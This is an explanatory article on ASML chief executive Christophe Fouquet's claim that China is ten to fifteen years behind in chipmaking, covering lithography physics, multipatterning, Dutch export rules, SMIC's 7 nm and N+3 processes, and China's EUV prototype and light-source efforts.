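# Christophe Fouquet on China's lag in lithography and its chances of building EUV machines

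## Fouquet, ASML and the machines that print chips

Christophe Fouquet is the president and chief executive of ASML, a Dutch company based in Veldhoven that makes lithography machines. These machines, also called scanners, print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. Only ASML sells the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and it has never sold one to China. Fouquet has said publicly that China is ten to fifteen years behind in advanced chipmaking, that nobody can easily copy the industry behind EUV, and that export controls that go too far will push China to build its own machines.

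Fouquet, a Frenchman born in 1973, trained as a physicist in Grenoble. He worked at two American makers of chip equipment, Applied Materials and KLA-Tencor, before joining ASML in 2008, according to the Milken Institute's short biography, *Christophe Fouquet*. At ASML he worked in marketing and product management, took over the applications division in 2013, ran the EUV business from 2018 to 2022 and then became chief business officer. ASML (2023) announced that he would follow two retiring co-presidents, Peter Wennink and Martin van den Brink, and he became chief executive in April 2024.

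Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes chips to other companies' designs, first used ASML's EUV machines commercially in 2019, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which uses ASML's history to estimate China's future progress. Fouquet was therefore in charge of EUV while it went from an expensive development programme to a factory tool, and few people know better what that took. He also has a stake in whether China can build its own machines, since China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025.

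### How a scanner prints, and why wavelength matters

A chip factory, or fab, builds a chip one layer at a time. For each layer, it deposits a film of material on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive substance. The wafer then goes into the scanner. Light passes through or reflects off a mask that carries the layer's pattern, and the optics shrink the image and focus it on a small field of the wafer. The scanner then moves the wafer and exposes the next field. Afterwards, the fab develops the resist, etches away the material that the resist leaves bare, strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, turning a wafer into a finished chip takes up to six months and hundreds of steps.

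A simple formula, the Rayleigh criterion, governs how fine a pattern the scanner can print:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance between neighboring lines in a dense row of parallel lines, and half of it is roughly the width of a single line. The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else, namely how the light strikes the mask, the design of the mask and the chemistry of the resist. Engineers can lower k1 with effort, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit, and 0.3 is demanding for a fab in high-volume production.

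Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 248 or 193 nanometres. In the most advanced of them, the immersion machines, a thin layer of water sits between the lens and the wafer. The water is there for the sake of the aperture. In air the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, whatever the quality of the lens; water bends light more strongly and lifts the ceiling to about 1.4. Immersion scanners reach 1.35. With k1 at 0.3, that gives

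0.3 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 43 nm.

EUV machines use light of 13.5 nm, and the standard model has an aperture of 0.33:

0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 12 nm.

EUV light has a wavelength fourteen times shorter than the light used in immersion machines, but the lines it prints are only about three and a half times finer because the aperture is a quarter as large. Glass and air absorb EUV light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum, which makes large apertures much harder to reach. ASML's newest EUV model has an aperture of 0.55, which would bring the half-pitch down to about 7 nm. The company expects the model to begin supporting volume production in 2027.

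The formula also shows why DUV resolution can barely improve further. The wavelength is fixed, the aperture is almost as large as water allows, and k1 cannot go below 0.25. Even at that limit, an immersion scanner cannot print finer than about 36 nm in one exposure. To go finer, a fab must either use a shorter wavelength or expose the layer more than once.

DUV machines still print most layers in microchips, and fabs use EUV on the same chip only for the layers with the finest detail. DUV machines are also far cheaper. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* puts an immersion DUV scanner at close to $90 million and an EUV machine at more than $200 million.

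### Multipatterning

Multipatterning builds one fine layer from several coarser passes. The most direct method splits the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the remaining lines in the gaps.

A cleverer way lets the thickness of a film set the spacing. Suppose a layer needs lines 20 nm wide with 20 nm between them, a pitch of 40 nm. An immersion scanner cannot print that in one exposure, but it can print a pitch of 80 nm. The fab then proceeds as follows:

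1. It prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm in a sacrificial material and trims each one to a width of 20 nm.
2. It deposits a film 20 nm thick over everything, so that the film also covers the side walls of the lines.
3. It etches straight down. The film disappears from all the flat surfaces and survives on the side walls.
4. It removes the original lines. Two thin walls now stand where each line stood, and the pitch has dropped to 40 nm.
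5. It etches this pattern into the layer below, and uses at least one more exposure, with another mask, to cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a break.

The fab can repeat the process to bring the pitch to 20 nm and the half-pitch to 10 nm, which is finer than a standard EUV machine can print in a single exposure at k1 = 0.3. In principle, then, a fab can reach EUV dimensions with DUV equipment, but doing this on millions of chips is expensive.

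One drawback of adding exposures is that chips take more time and money to make. Each added exposure needs its own mask and scanner pass, along with more coating, etching and cleaning, so a fab needs more machines to produce the same number of wafers.

Alignment is harder to solve. Each new pattern has to line up exactly with the one already there, and engineers call any misalignment overlay error. An overlay error of 2.4 nm is 6% of the width of a 40 nm line but 12% of the width of a 20 nm line, so narrower lines leave less room for error while requiring more passes, each of which can go wrong. The width of the lines also varies. ASML combines the two kinds of error in a measure it calls edge placement error, and warns that a slight deviation can make an entire chip fail.

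Each extra pass also lowers yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and the losses multiply. If each extra pass spoiled one chip in a hundred (an invented figure, for illustration), thirty extra passes would leave 74% of the chips working. ASML has a commercial reason to emphasize these drawbacks, because it sells the machine that makes the extra passes unnecessary. But Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning Advancements For EUV* lists the same drawbacks, and they follow from the process itself. Multipatterning works, but it becomes less profitable with every round. The AI Futures Project estimates that multipatterning with immersion DUV is practical down to the 7 nm generation and potentially 5 nm, though China's leading chipmaker has apparently not yet achieved a viable yield at 5 nm.

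### Why a 7 nm chip has no 7 nm lines

"7 nm" is the name of a node, or generation of manufacturing, not a measurement. Until some time in the 1990s, the number roughly matched a real dimension on the chip, such as the length of a transistor's gate. Later gains came increasingly from new transistor shapes and tighter layouts, but chipmakers kept multiplying the number by about 0.7 for each generation, going from 10 to 7 to 5. They used that factor because lines 0.7 times as wide once meant twice as many transistors in the same area.

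The finest wires on TSMC's 7 nm process have a pitch of about 40 nm, so a half-pitch of about 20 nm. This is the case in the numbered steps above, and it explains how TSMC could begin 7 nm production in 2018 with immersion DUV and no EUV. Process names also can't be compared reliably between companies. In 2021 Intel renamed a process it had called 10 nm "Intel 7", on the grounds that it performed like its competitors' 7 nm.

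Scanner labels cause the same confusion, which will matter for the Chinese machines. A "28 nm scanner" is suited to the 28 nm node, but it does not print 28 nm lines. The wires at that node are coarse enough for an immersion scanner to print in one exposure. With multipatterning, such a machine can make chips at more advanced nodes. ASML's NXT:1950i, which first shipped in 2009, could handle processes down to 22 nm with double patterning, according to the AI Futures Project. How advanced a node a machine can handle depends largely on its overlay and how steadily it runs, which the label doesn't indicate.

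### What China may buy

China has never been able to buy an EUV machine. In 2019, the first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of one, and the block has held since. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there, nor any component specially designed for one. Nobody has made evidence for the suspicion public, and it is hard to see how a machine that weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing could run for long without its maker noticing. However, ASML's denial covers only what the company itself shipped, not parts resold on the second-hand market.

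The rules for immersion DUV machines draw finer distinctions. The Netherlands has required licences for the better machines since 1 September 2023, and it extended the requirement on 7 September 2024. The technical annex to the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), published in the Staatscourant, the Dutch official gazette, covers scanners that use light of 193 nm or longer and can resolve 45 nm or less, with k1 set at 0.25. Under the Rayleigh formula, those scanners need a numerical aperture of at least 1.07. Only immersion machines can reach that, so the rule excludes dry DUV scanners without mentioning water.

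The order classifies immersion machines by overlay, the error in aligning one pattern on another. The 2023 rules covered scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, and the 2024 extension added those above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm. Overlay is a sensible criterion because multipatterning requires aligning several patterns accurately, and machines that could print much the same pattern in a single exposure differ in how well they do this.

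ASML (2024) said the extension affected the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i; the NXT:2000i and its successors already needed a Dutch licence. The company called it a technical change, and for ASML it largely was one, because the two older models had until then needed a licence from Washington, and the extension moved that decision to the Dutch government. In *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the Government of the Netherlands says that officials assess each application separately and that "this is not an export ban". The explanatory note in the gazette gives an estimate of nine applications at the outset and about five a year after that.

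Two later changes did not alter this structure. A small expansion took effect in April 2025, and ASML expected it to have no impact on its business. In November 2025, the scanners with the tightest overlay moved from the Dutch order to the European Union's common list of dual-use goods, while those between 1.50 and 2.40 nm stayed under Dutch rules. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) also requires a licence for add-ons that raise the hourly output of a controlled scanner by 1% or more. These thresholds appear to have still been in force in December 2026. The MATCH Act, a US bill, would go much further. On 5 December, 葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that Congress was still trying to attach it to the annual defence bill.

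Whether a Chinese fab may receive a scanner depends on the fab as well as the model. The United States requires licences for dealings with certain Chinese companies, and it limits the support that Americans may give to China's advanced fabs, even for equipment that is not American. Whether by design or not, Chinese buyers can still obtain the NXT:1980Di under licence, and that machine can make 7 nm chips with multipatterning.

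### The Chinese companies

SMIC, a chipmaker founded in 2000, makes chips to other firms' designs, as TSMC does, and runs China's most advanced production lines. It is much smaller than TSMC, with revenue of $8 billion in 2024 against TSMC's $122 billion in 2025. Huawei, the telecommunications and smartphone company, lost access to TSMC's fabs in September 2020. It has since backed Chinese chip equipment, and the AI Futures Project thinks it may be coordinating several nominally separate efforts.

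The two most important Chinese builders of scanners are SMEE and Yuliangsheng. SMEE, based in Shanghai, started in 2002 with the explicit aim of making DUV machines in China, and for most of the time since it has been the state's main hope in the field. The only machines it has sold steadily are simpler ones that use 365 nm light, mostly for packaging finished chips. Yuliangsheng, apparently founded in 2022, is much more secretive. Its parent is SiCarrier, an equipment maker that came out of Huawei in 2021 and has financial support from the Shenzhen government. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng immersion scanner made for the 28 nm node.

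## What "ten to fifteen years behind" measures

Since taking over at ASML, Fouquet has estimated several times how many years China is behind the leading edge, and his figure has hardly changed. He said about a decade in July 2024, and ten to fifteen years from December 2024 on. Accounts differ on what he was measuring. Some apply the number to Chinese chips, and one applies a similar number to the machines ASML sells to China.

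### What he said, and when

In July 2024, less than three months into the job, Fouquet told the German business paper Handelsblatt that China was a decade behind the United States in chip technology, as paraphrased by Lim (2024) in *China is still a decade behind the U.S. in chip technology*. He presumably meant the United States and its partners, since the most advanced fabs are TSMC's, in Taiwan. Arguing against further restrictions, he said Europe could not make even half of the chips it needed, so there was no point in stopping China from making the older kinds. Sterling (2024), in *ASML CEO*, reported that he argued at a Citi conference in New York that September that the existing restrictions were already slowing Chinese chipmaking.

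Fouquet gave the range of ten to fifteen years in an interview with the Dutch newspaper NRC in December 2024. In the machine translation in Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*, he says that because of the ban on EUV exports "China will lag 10 to 15 years behind the West". TrendForce's *U.S. EUV Export Ban Causes China's Chip-Making to Lag* (2024), which relies on a Taiwanese newspaper, also attributes the lag to the ban. He was therefore describing China's lag in making chips without EUV machines, not estimating how long Chinese engineers would need to build one.

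The tense also matters, because "will lag" allows for a gap that opens over the years as other chipmakers move ahead with EUV, whereas "is behind", in the Tom's Hardware headline, is a claim that anyone can check today. The same article gives the outlet's own estimate that a Chinese EUV industry would take ten to fifteen years to build at best. That estimate measures something different from Fouquet's, but the matching numbers help explain why readers took his figure for a forecast about Chinese EUV machines.

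In early 2025, Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, interviewed Fouquet on the podcast In Good Company, in Norges Bank Investment Management's episode *ASML CEO*. DIGITIMES Asia's *ASML CEO signals US advantage as China faces 10~15 year gap* cited the interview and described the gap as one "in advanced chip technology", which again suggests that the figure refers to chips.

The latest statement is the hardest to establish precisely. On 25 November 2026, the news company Semafor released an interview with Fouquet on its podcast Future Proof. Two days later, an article on a Chinese news portal, 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), reported his view that China's advanced semiconductor technology is ten to fifteen years behind the international level because it lacks EUV. The article is second-hand and doesn't quote him. Its headline also changes the meaning to China still needing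 ten to fifteen years to catch up.

On 2 December the portal carried another account of the same interview, 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉* (2026). In it, Fouquet says that the machines ASML sells to China are more than ten years behind the leading edge, and that continuing to sell them preserves the gap. The article does not mention ten to fifteen years. "More than ten years" is consistent with the November article, which says that those machines use a platform from 2015 and that ASML has gone through eight generations since. Both articles come from the same Chinese news service, so neither confirms the other. Fouquet may well have repeated his old range, but a writer may also have attached the familiar figure to a remark about export machines, so it is uncertain whether he gave the figure himself in November 2026.

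### Three different gaps

The AI Futures Project complains that public statements such as Fouquet's lack specificity, and it has a point. "Years behind" can mean at least three things. Chip lag is the time between the leading maker's first sales of chips at a node and a Chinese maker's first sales at that node. Tool lag is the time between an ASML machine and a Chinese-built machine of similar ability. Catch-up time runs forward from today to some goal that China has yet to reach. The numbers come out very differently:

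| What is compared | Dates | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip lag at 7 nm | TSMC 2018, SMIC 2021 to 2023 | 3 to 5 years |
| Chip lag at 5 nm, if SMIC's newest process counts | TSMC 2020, SMIC late 2025 | about 5 years |
| Age of the DUV platform that ASML sells to China | 2015, seen from 2026 | 11 years |
| Tool lag in immersion DUV | ASML 2007, Yuliangsheng 2025 | 18 years |
| Catch-up time to a Chinese EUV machine, as a Zeiss executive estimates it | from 2026 | about 15 years |

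China is less than ten years behind in making chips but more than fifteen years behind in making lithography machines. The ten-to-fifteen-year figure matches the age of the machines ASML exports to China, but that age reflects what governments allow ASML to sell and is not a good measure of what Chinese companies can do.

The estimate of the tool lag rests on the AI Futures Project's judgement that Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner, which came to light in 2025, is about level with ASML's systems of 2007. If anything, this understates the lag, because the Chinese machine is a prototype under test, while ASML was already selling its machines to chipmakers in 2007. The gap may be wider for EUV. An analyst in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* judges China's work to be about where ASML's was in 2004.

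The length of a lag can differ from the time needed to catch up. ASML took eight years to get from its 2007 systems to the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, and TSMC began selling such chips three years later. A Chinese toolmaker that started eighteen years behind and moved at ASML's pace would therefore need eight to eleven years to reach 7 nm production.

Catching up with ASML itself is another matter, because ASML keeps moving. Suppose the follower starts L years behind and covers in one year what took the leader s years. It then reaches a fixed goal, one that the leader needed G years to reach from the same starting point, after G / s years. It draws level with the leader only after

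L / (s − 1) years,

and never if s is 1 or less. With a lag of 18 years and a follower half as fast again as the leader (s = 1.5, an invented figure), the 7 nm goal takes between five and seven and a half years, and drawing level takes thirty-six. An estimate of catch-up time means little until its author names the goal. The Zeiss executive did name one. 黃 (2026), in *稱中國拚自製EUV還差15年 ASML關鍵供應商示警*, relays the view of the technology chief of Zeiss's semiconductor division, which supplies ASML's optics, that China may need about fifteen more years to develop its own EUV machine.

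Fouquet's statement in NRC was about chips, so chip lag is the fairest test of it. A lag of ten to fifteen years would have put China's first 7 nm chips between 2028 and 2033, and its first 5 nm chips between 2030 and 2035. SMIC beat the 7 nm dates by at least five years. Whether it has also beaten the 5 nm dates depends on whether its newest process counts as 5 nm.

### How SMIC got to 7 nm, and perhaps further

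SMIC did it with ASML's machines. It had reportedly ordered an EUV scanner and never received it, but ASML kept shipping advanced immersion models, including the NXT:2000i, which according to Tom's Hardware can make chips on 7 nm and 5 nm-class processes. China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project. SMIC also benefited from hiring Liang Mong Song, its co-chief executive, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung and brought engineers with him. The AI Futures Project credits them with making SMIC a global player.

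SMIC says very little about its advanced processes, which it calls N+1, N+2 and N+3, counting from its 14 nm generation. Most of what outsiders know comes from TechInsights, a Canadian company that buys products, takes the chips out and examines them under electron microscopes. In July 2022 TechInsights reported that it had found a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in a bitcoin mining machine, and that the chip had been on sale since 2021. The chip looked like a close copy of TSMC's 7 nm technology. But a mining chip is an easy first product, because it repeats one small circuit many times and needs little memory. A phone processor combines dense logic with dense memory, and TechInsights was cautious about whether SMIC had mastered both.

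In September 2023, TechInsights opened Huawei's Mate 60 Pro and found a processor, the Kirin 9000S, that SMIC had made on its N+2 process. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, so the chip lag is three years if we count SMIC's 2021 mining chip and five if we count only the phone processor.

SMIC's N+3 process appeared at the end of 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. If N+3 is a 5 nm process, SMIC was five years behind TSMC, and Huawei was roughly back where it had been in 2020, when TSMC made Huawei's last 5 nm phone processors before American rules cut off the supply.

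TechInsights described N+3 as a scaled-down extension of SMIC's 7 nm technology, not an equivalent of 5 nm, and found its features substantially larger than those of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Node names have no official thresholds, but N+3 packs fewer transistors into a given area than those processes do, so "5 nm-class" is generous and the lag at 5 nm is at least five years. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project still called 7 nm China's most advanced node. That is compatible with the Kirin 9030 being on sale, because a chipmaker can sell chips long before it gets enough working ones per wafer to make a profit, if the customer or the state covers the loss.

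### Cost, yield and room to shrink

According to 凤凰网's account of the Semafor interview, Fouquet grants that DUV machines with multipatterning can produce some advanced chips. But he says the extra exposures and process steps raise costs, lower yield, and make it harder for China to close the remaining gap.

On cost and yield the reported figures support him. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC was charging 40 to 50% more than TSMC for production at 7 nm and 5 nm, and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. These two disadvantages multiply, because

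cost per working chip = price per wafer / (chips per wafer × yield).

If the premium applied to whole wafers, a customer of SMIC was paying at least 4.2 times as much as a customer of TSMC for each working chip of the same size. (If the premium already applied to working chips, SMIC was bearing the loss from the low yield, and the customer paid only the 40 to 50%.)

Yields do improve with practice. In February 2025 the same newspaper reported that close to 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips were working, up from about 20% a year earlier, and that this had made their production profitable for the first time. Such percentages say little unless one knows the size of the chip. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random, and the share of chips without a defect is

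yield = e^(−A × D),

where A is the area of the chip and D the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Take 0.14 defects per square centimetre, an invented value. A phone processor of 1 square centimetre would then have a yield of 87%, and an AI chip of 6 square centimetres, made on the same line on the same day, a yield of 43%. A fab with poor yields on AI chips may therefore do quite well with phones. This is one reason to expect new Chinese processes to appear in Huawei's phones first, and to be careful about inferring from a phone that SMIC could make large AI chips on the same process in quantity.

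The extra cost matters less to buyers with fewer alternatives. A company that can buy from TSMC would be foolish to pay four times as much, but Huawei can't, so it must choose between an expensive chip from SMIC and an older one. Fouquet's point about cost explains why SMIC doesn't threaten TSMC on the open market, but it doesn't show that SMIC will stop making these chips.

His claim about the room left is harder to test. With multipatterning, alignment and yield become limits before resolution does. Multipatterning also relies less on the scanner and more on the machines that deposit and etch the films, and the AI Futures Project notes that export controls already cover advanced machines of those kinds. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, also sees a limit to how far Chinese chipmakers can go with older equipment while EUV is out of reach and access to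 DUV is tightening. The limit is mostly economic, so it is less strict than it sounds. N+3 is some evidence for Fouquet's claim, because SMIC had advanced by less than a full node more than two years after the Kirin 9000S.

TSMC's 7 nm chips are also evidence against Fouquet. TSMC made them in 2018 with immersion machines of the same generation as those ASML may still sell to China, so an eleven-year-old platform can make chips that are only eight years behind. ASML's standard defence of its sales to China is that the machines are old, but their age overstates how far behind the chips are.

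### A number that has not moved

If Fouquet did repeat his range of ten to fifteen years in November 2026, it had not changed in almost two years. If the range measures how long China needs to catch up, the projected date moved from 2034–2039 in December 2024 to 2036–2041 in late 2026, and China came no closer to catching up. The same range is more favourable to China if it measures how far behind China is now. Staying a constant distance behind TSMC and ASML means advancing as fast as they do, which would be a considerable achievement without EUV.

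In the same article, 凤凰网 attributes to him the claim that the gap keeps widening as leading fabs develop new processes with EUV. Neither reading agrees with that claim, because a widening gap should have produced a larger number.

A rough way to check the lag is to count the years since TSMC began producing chips at the level of China's best process. In December 2024 China's best was 7 nm, which TSMC had reached in 2018, so the gap was six years. In December 2026 the gap is still six years if N+3 counts as 5 nm, and eight if it does not. Going by the teardown, it is somewhere between the two, so China has fallen further behind since 2024, but by less than the two years it would have lost if it had made no progress. A range of ten to fifteen years is too wide to show a change of that size. The simplest explanation for the constant number may be that Fouquet is using a rule of thumb and has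 had no reason to recalculate it.

A lag measured in years also doesn't show differences in quantity. According to the same article, ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025, expected to deliver about 65 in 2026 and was aiming for more than 80 in 2027, none of them for China. SMIC could stay the same number of nodes behind TSMC while falling further behind in the number of advanced chips it can make.

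The estimate also serves ASML's interests. A large gap suggests that the existing controls work and that Washington has no need to tighten them, and if the gap is as large as Fouquet says, selling China a machine from 2015 looks harmless. The estimate may still be right, but ASML's interest in it is a reason to prefer a version that can be tested. TSMC began volume production at 3 nm at the end of 2022. If China's chips lag by ten to fifteen years at the nodes where EUV matters most, no Chinese company will sell a 3 nm-class chip before the end of 2032.

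## Whether China can build a working EUV machine

Fouquet's ten to fifteen years refers to chips. He has been vaguer about how long China would need to build an EUV machine. In April 2025 he said "many, many years", according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). He explained why in May 2026, in TechCrunch's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*, an interview that ran under the line "No one is coming for us". With the implicit steps filled in, his argument goes like this:

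1. An EUV machine joins many parts that are each close to the limit of what anyone can make.
2. The few companies that can make those parts work for ASML and may not supply a rival.
3. ASML learned to make the parts work together over years of use in its customers' fabs, and nobody can read that knowledge off a drawing.
4. So a copy takes about as long as the original.

The conclusion also assumes that a follower has to repeat most of the work. ASML spent part of its time finding out what works and the rest making it work well enough to sell, and a follower can skip much of the finding out. Fouquet gave some indication of how that time was divided when he told TechCrunch that ASML could build the machine only because 80% of it already existed in earlier products. The one remaining problem was getting EUV light, he said, and "that alone took 20 years".

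### Making the light

No ordinary lamp or laser gives enough light at 13.5 nm, so ASML makes it from a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. In *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, van Gerven (2026) describes how the machine sends a stream of microscopic tin droplets through a vacuum chamber and fires carbon dioxide laser pulses at them about 50,000 times a second. Each pulse turns a droplet into plasma at around 200,000 degrees Celsius, and the plasma gives off EUV light. A curved mirror called the collector gathers some of that light and focuses it into the scanner.

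Tin emits more efficiently at 13.5 nm than the alternatives, but it also produces debris. According to 钛媒体's *厚度决定速度*, a Chinese column on the EUV supply chain, the debris settles on the collector mirror and lowers its reflectivity, and more power wears the mirror out faster. A fab needs high power and a clean mirror at the same time for months, while a laboratory can demonstrate each separately.

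Very little of the energy reaches the wafer. The share of laser energy that becomes usable EUV light is the conversion efficiency, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts the level needed for commercial use at roughly 5.5%. The light then has to bounce off a series of mirrors coated with thin layers of molybdenum and silicon. Even a very good one reflects only about 70%, so after ten reflections

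0.7^10 ≈ 0.03

or about 3% of the light is left. ASML therefore needed a powerful source before the machine made economic sense. Its 250-watt source of 2018 supported 125 wafers an hour. Its production sources now deliver roughly 600 watts, and heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that the company expects to have 1,000 watts ready for mass production by 2030.

China can skip some of this history. The AI Futures Project gives the example of xenon, which ASML worked on as the fuel before it settled on tin. The basic design and decades of research papers are public. If the light was the one unsolved problem, as Fouquet says, then China is copying the part whose solution is best known. But ASML had an advantage in the other 80% that he mentions, because it already had precise wafer stages, alignment systems and software from its DUV machines. China's first immersion DUV machines, from the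 state-owned company Aishengna, only went into low-volume production in 2026.

### The companies behind the parts

ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components. Only a handful of the suppliers are irreplaceable. Carl Zeiss SMT, the semiconductor arm of the German optics company, makes the mirrors and supplies its EUV optics only to ASML, which owns 24.9% of it. ASML bought Cymer, the American maker of the light source, in 2013. The German company Trumpf makes the drive laser, which weighs more than 17 tonnes, and 钛媒体 reports that it too has a long-term exclusive agreement with ASML.

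The mirrors are probably the best evidence for Fouquet's first two premises. A single one takes months to make. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that ASML and Zeiss took more than eight years to redesign the projection optics and the illumination system for the new model with the 0.55 aperture. They already had the people, the measuring equipment and a working machine to start from, so ignorance of how EUV works doesn't explain the time it took.

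The exclusive contracts haven't kept all such parts out of China, though. Reuters found that Chinese engineers salvage parts from older ASML machines and buy others from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that China's flagship DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses sold only to ASML. Engineers can take second-hand parts apart or use them to get a prototype running, but they can't supply a production line this way, and China would still depend on the original suppliers.

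钛媒体 makes the better objection that China now has its own supplier for nearly every part of the light source, including collector mirrors from a research institute in Changchun and vacuum equipment from several firms. This is real progress, but the parts may not be good enough, and one weak component can hold up the rest. The AI Futures Project points to photoresist, where Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market even for the DUV kinds and have barely begun research on the EUV kind.

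### Years in the fab

EUV began in American national laboratories, and Intel paid for much of the work, according to CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. An industry consortium formed in 1997, and ASML joined two years later. ASML shipped demonstration machines in 2006, a full prototype in 2010 and its first high-volume production model in 2017. TSMC started making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020, 23 years after the consortium began.

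Fouquet told TechCrunch that ASML produced its first EUV picture thirty years ago, then needed twenty years of hard work to turn the technology into a manufacturing system. ASML did much of that work with customers. TSMC, Intel and Samsung all invested in the company, and the TSMC director responsible for EUV described TSMC and ASML as "one team". Canon and Nikon both knew how to build excellent scanners but never developed an EUV manufacturing system.

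China is trying to build an EUV machine by hiring experts and funding the rest of the work. The government offered semiconductor experts working abroad signing bonuses starting at three to five million yuan, and Reuters reports that the recruits include Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology. Fouquet says ASML has nobody in China trained on EUV because it separated its Chinese staff from the technology early on. That may well be true of ASML's employees, but it does not cover Lin and the other recruits, who had left the company.

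The third phase of China's national chip fund has about $48 billion to invest, with lithography as an explicit target. ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research and development over 17 years. ASML's suppliers also had to believe that EUV would be profitable before they invested, whereas Chinese suppliers need only believe that the state will keep paying.

Money helps less inside the fab. When a wafer comes out bad, engineers have to work out whether the scanner or one of several hundred other steps caused it, and the AI Futures Project thinks Chinese chipmakers may be worse at this than TSMC was. Their low yields on advanced processes also leave them fewer good wafers to test with. A fab that can still use an ASML machine loses output whenever it tries a domestic one. I expect this premise to hold up best, because chipmakers can't buy this kind of experience and former ASML engineers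 have only part of it.

### The Shenzhen prototype

The most advanced publicly known Chinese effort is a machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, which Reuters revealed in December 2025. A team of former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025. The state runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. Some recruits worked under false names. About a hundred recent graduates take lithography components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they succeed.

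The prototype generates EUV light, and the Changchun institute fed that light into its optical system, but the machine had not produced a working chip. The team failed to match the size of ASML's machine and made its own many times larger to get more power. It fills nearly a whole factory floor. Its main weakness is the optics, because the researchers have struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

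In August 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the machine had still not exposed a wafer, and no later report of an exposed wafer appears to have surfaced. TrendForce (2026) recounts an earlier rumour, never confirmed by a primary source, that Huawei would begin trial production with an EUV machine in the second quarter of 2025 and full-scale manufacturing in 2026.

Fouquet said in May 2026 that the facts pointed to "very little, if any, progress at all". That is too dismissive of a machine that makes EUV light and steers it through optics, although it is an early step by his own measure, in which a first picture came twenty years before a product. He also argued that nobody can reverse-engineer a machine they don't have. ASML counts 314 EUV machines in use and 26 retired, none of them in China. That contradicts Washington's suspicion that a complete machine had reached the country, but the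 Shenzhen team didn't need one because it had parts and people who remembered how the parts fit together.

### Langdao's fifteen watts

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai company founded in 2024 with roots in a Tsinghua University laboratory, showed a prototype EUV light source at an industrial fair. Like ASML's, it uses a laser and tin. Staff at the stand said that 90% of it was Chinese, that it could be used for exposure tests and that mass production was three to five years away, according to 上观新闻's *上观：中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%，目前距离量产还需3—5年*. The company lists an EUV output of more than 15 watts and a continuous running time of more than 100 hours.

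Exposure time is inversely proportional to power if the optics and the resist stay the same. Against ASML's 600 watts, a 15-watt source would take

600 / 15 = 40

times as long to expose the same wafer. But the two figures may not describe the same thing. ASML customarily quotes the power at the point where light enters the scanner, after the collector. Langdao's product page does not state where it measured its output, as EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) points out.

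The 15 watts were probably measured at the plasma, unless the conversion efficiency is well above 2%. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives a laser power of 1,000 watts and an efficiency above 2%. At exactly 2%, the plasma would emit 20 watts of usable light. A collector that reflects at most 70% could pass on no more than 14 watts, even if it caught all the light. If the 15 watts were measured at the plasma and half of that light reached the scanner, the factor would be eighty instead of forty.

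Two other Chinese groups have done better on single measures. Lin Nan's group reached a conversion efficiency of 3.42% with a solid-state laser, which is more compact than a carbon dioxide laser (胡, 何 and colleagues, 2025, *1 μm 激光激发固体 Sn 靶等离子体 EUV 辐射特性实验研究*). But they fired it at a solid piece of tin, which is much easier to hit than tens of thousands of droplets a second. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts by heating the tin with an electric discharge. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* describes China's discharge sources as a version of 15-year-old Western technology with a twentieth of the power. Only one scanner with such a source was ever delivered, to the Belgian research centre imec in 2011.

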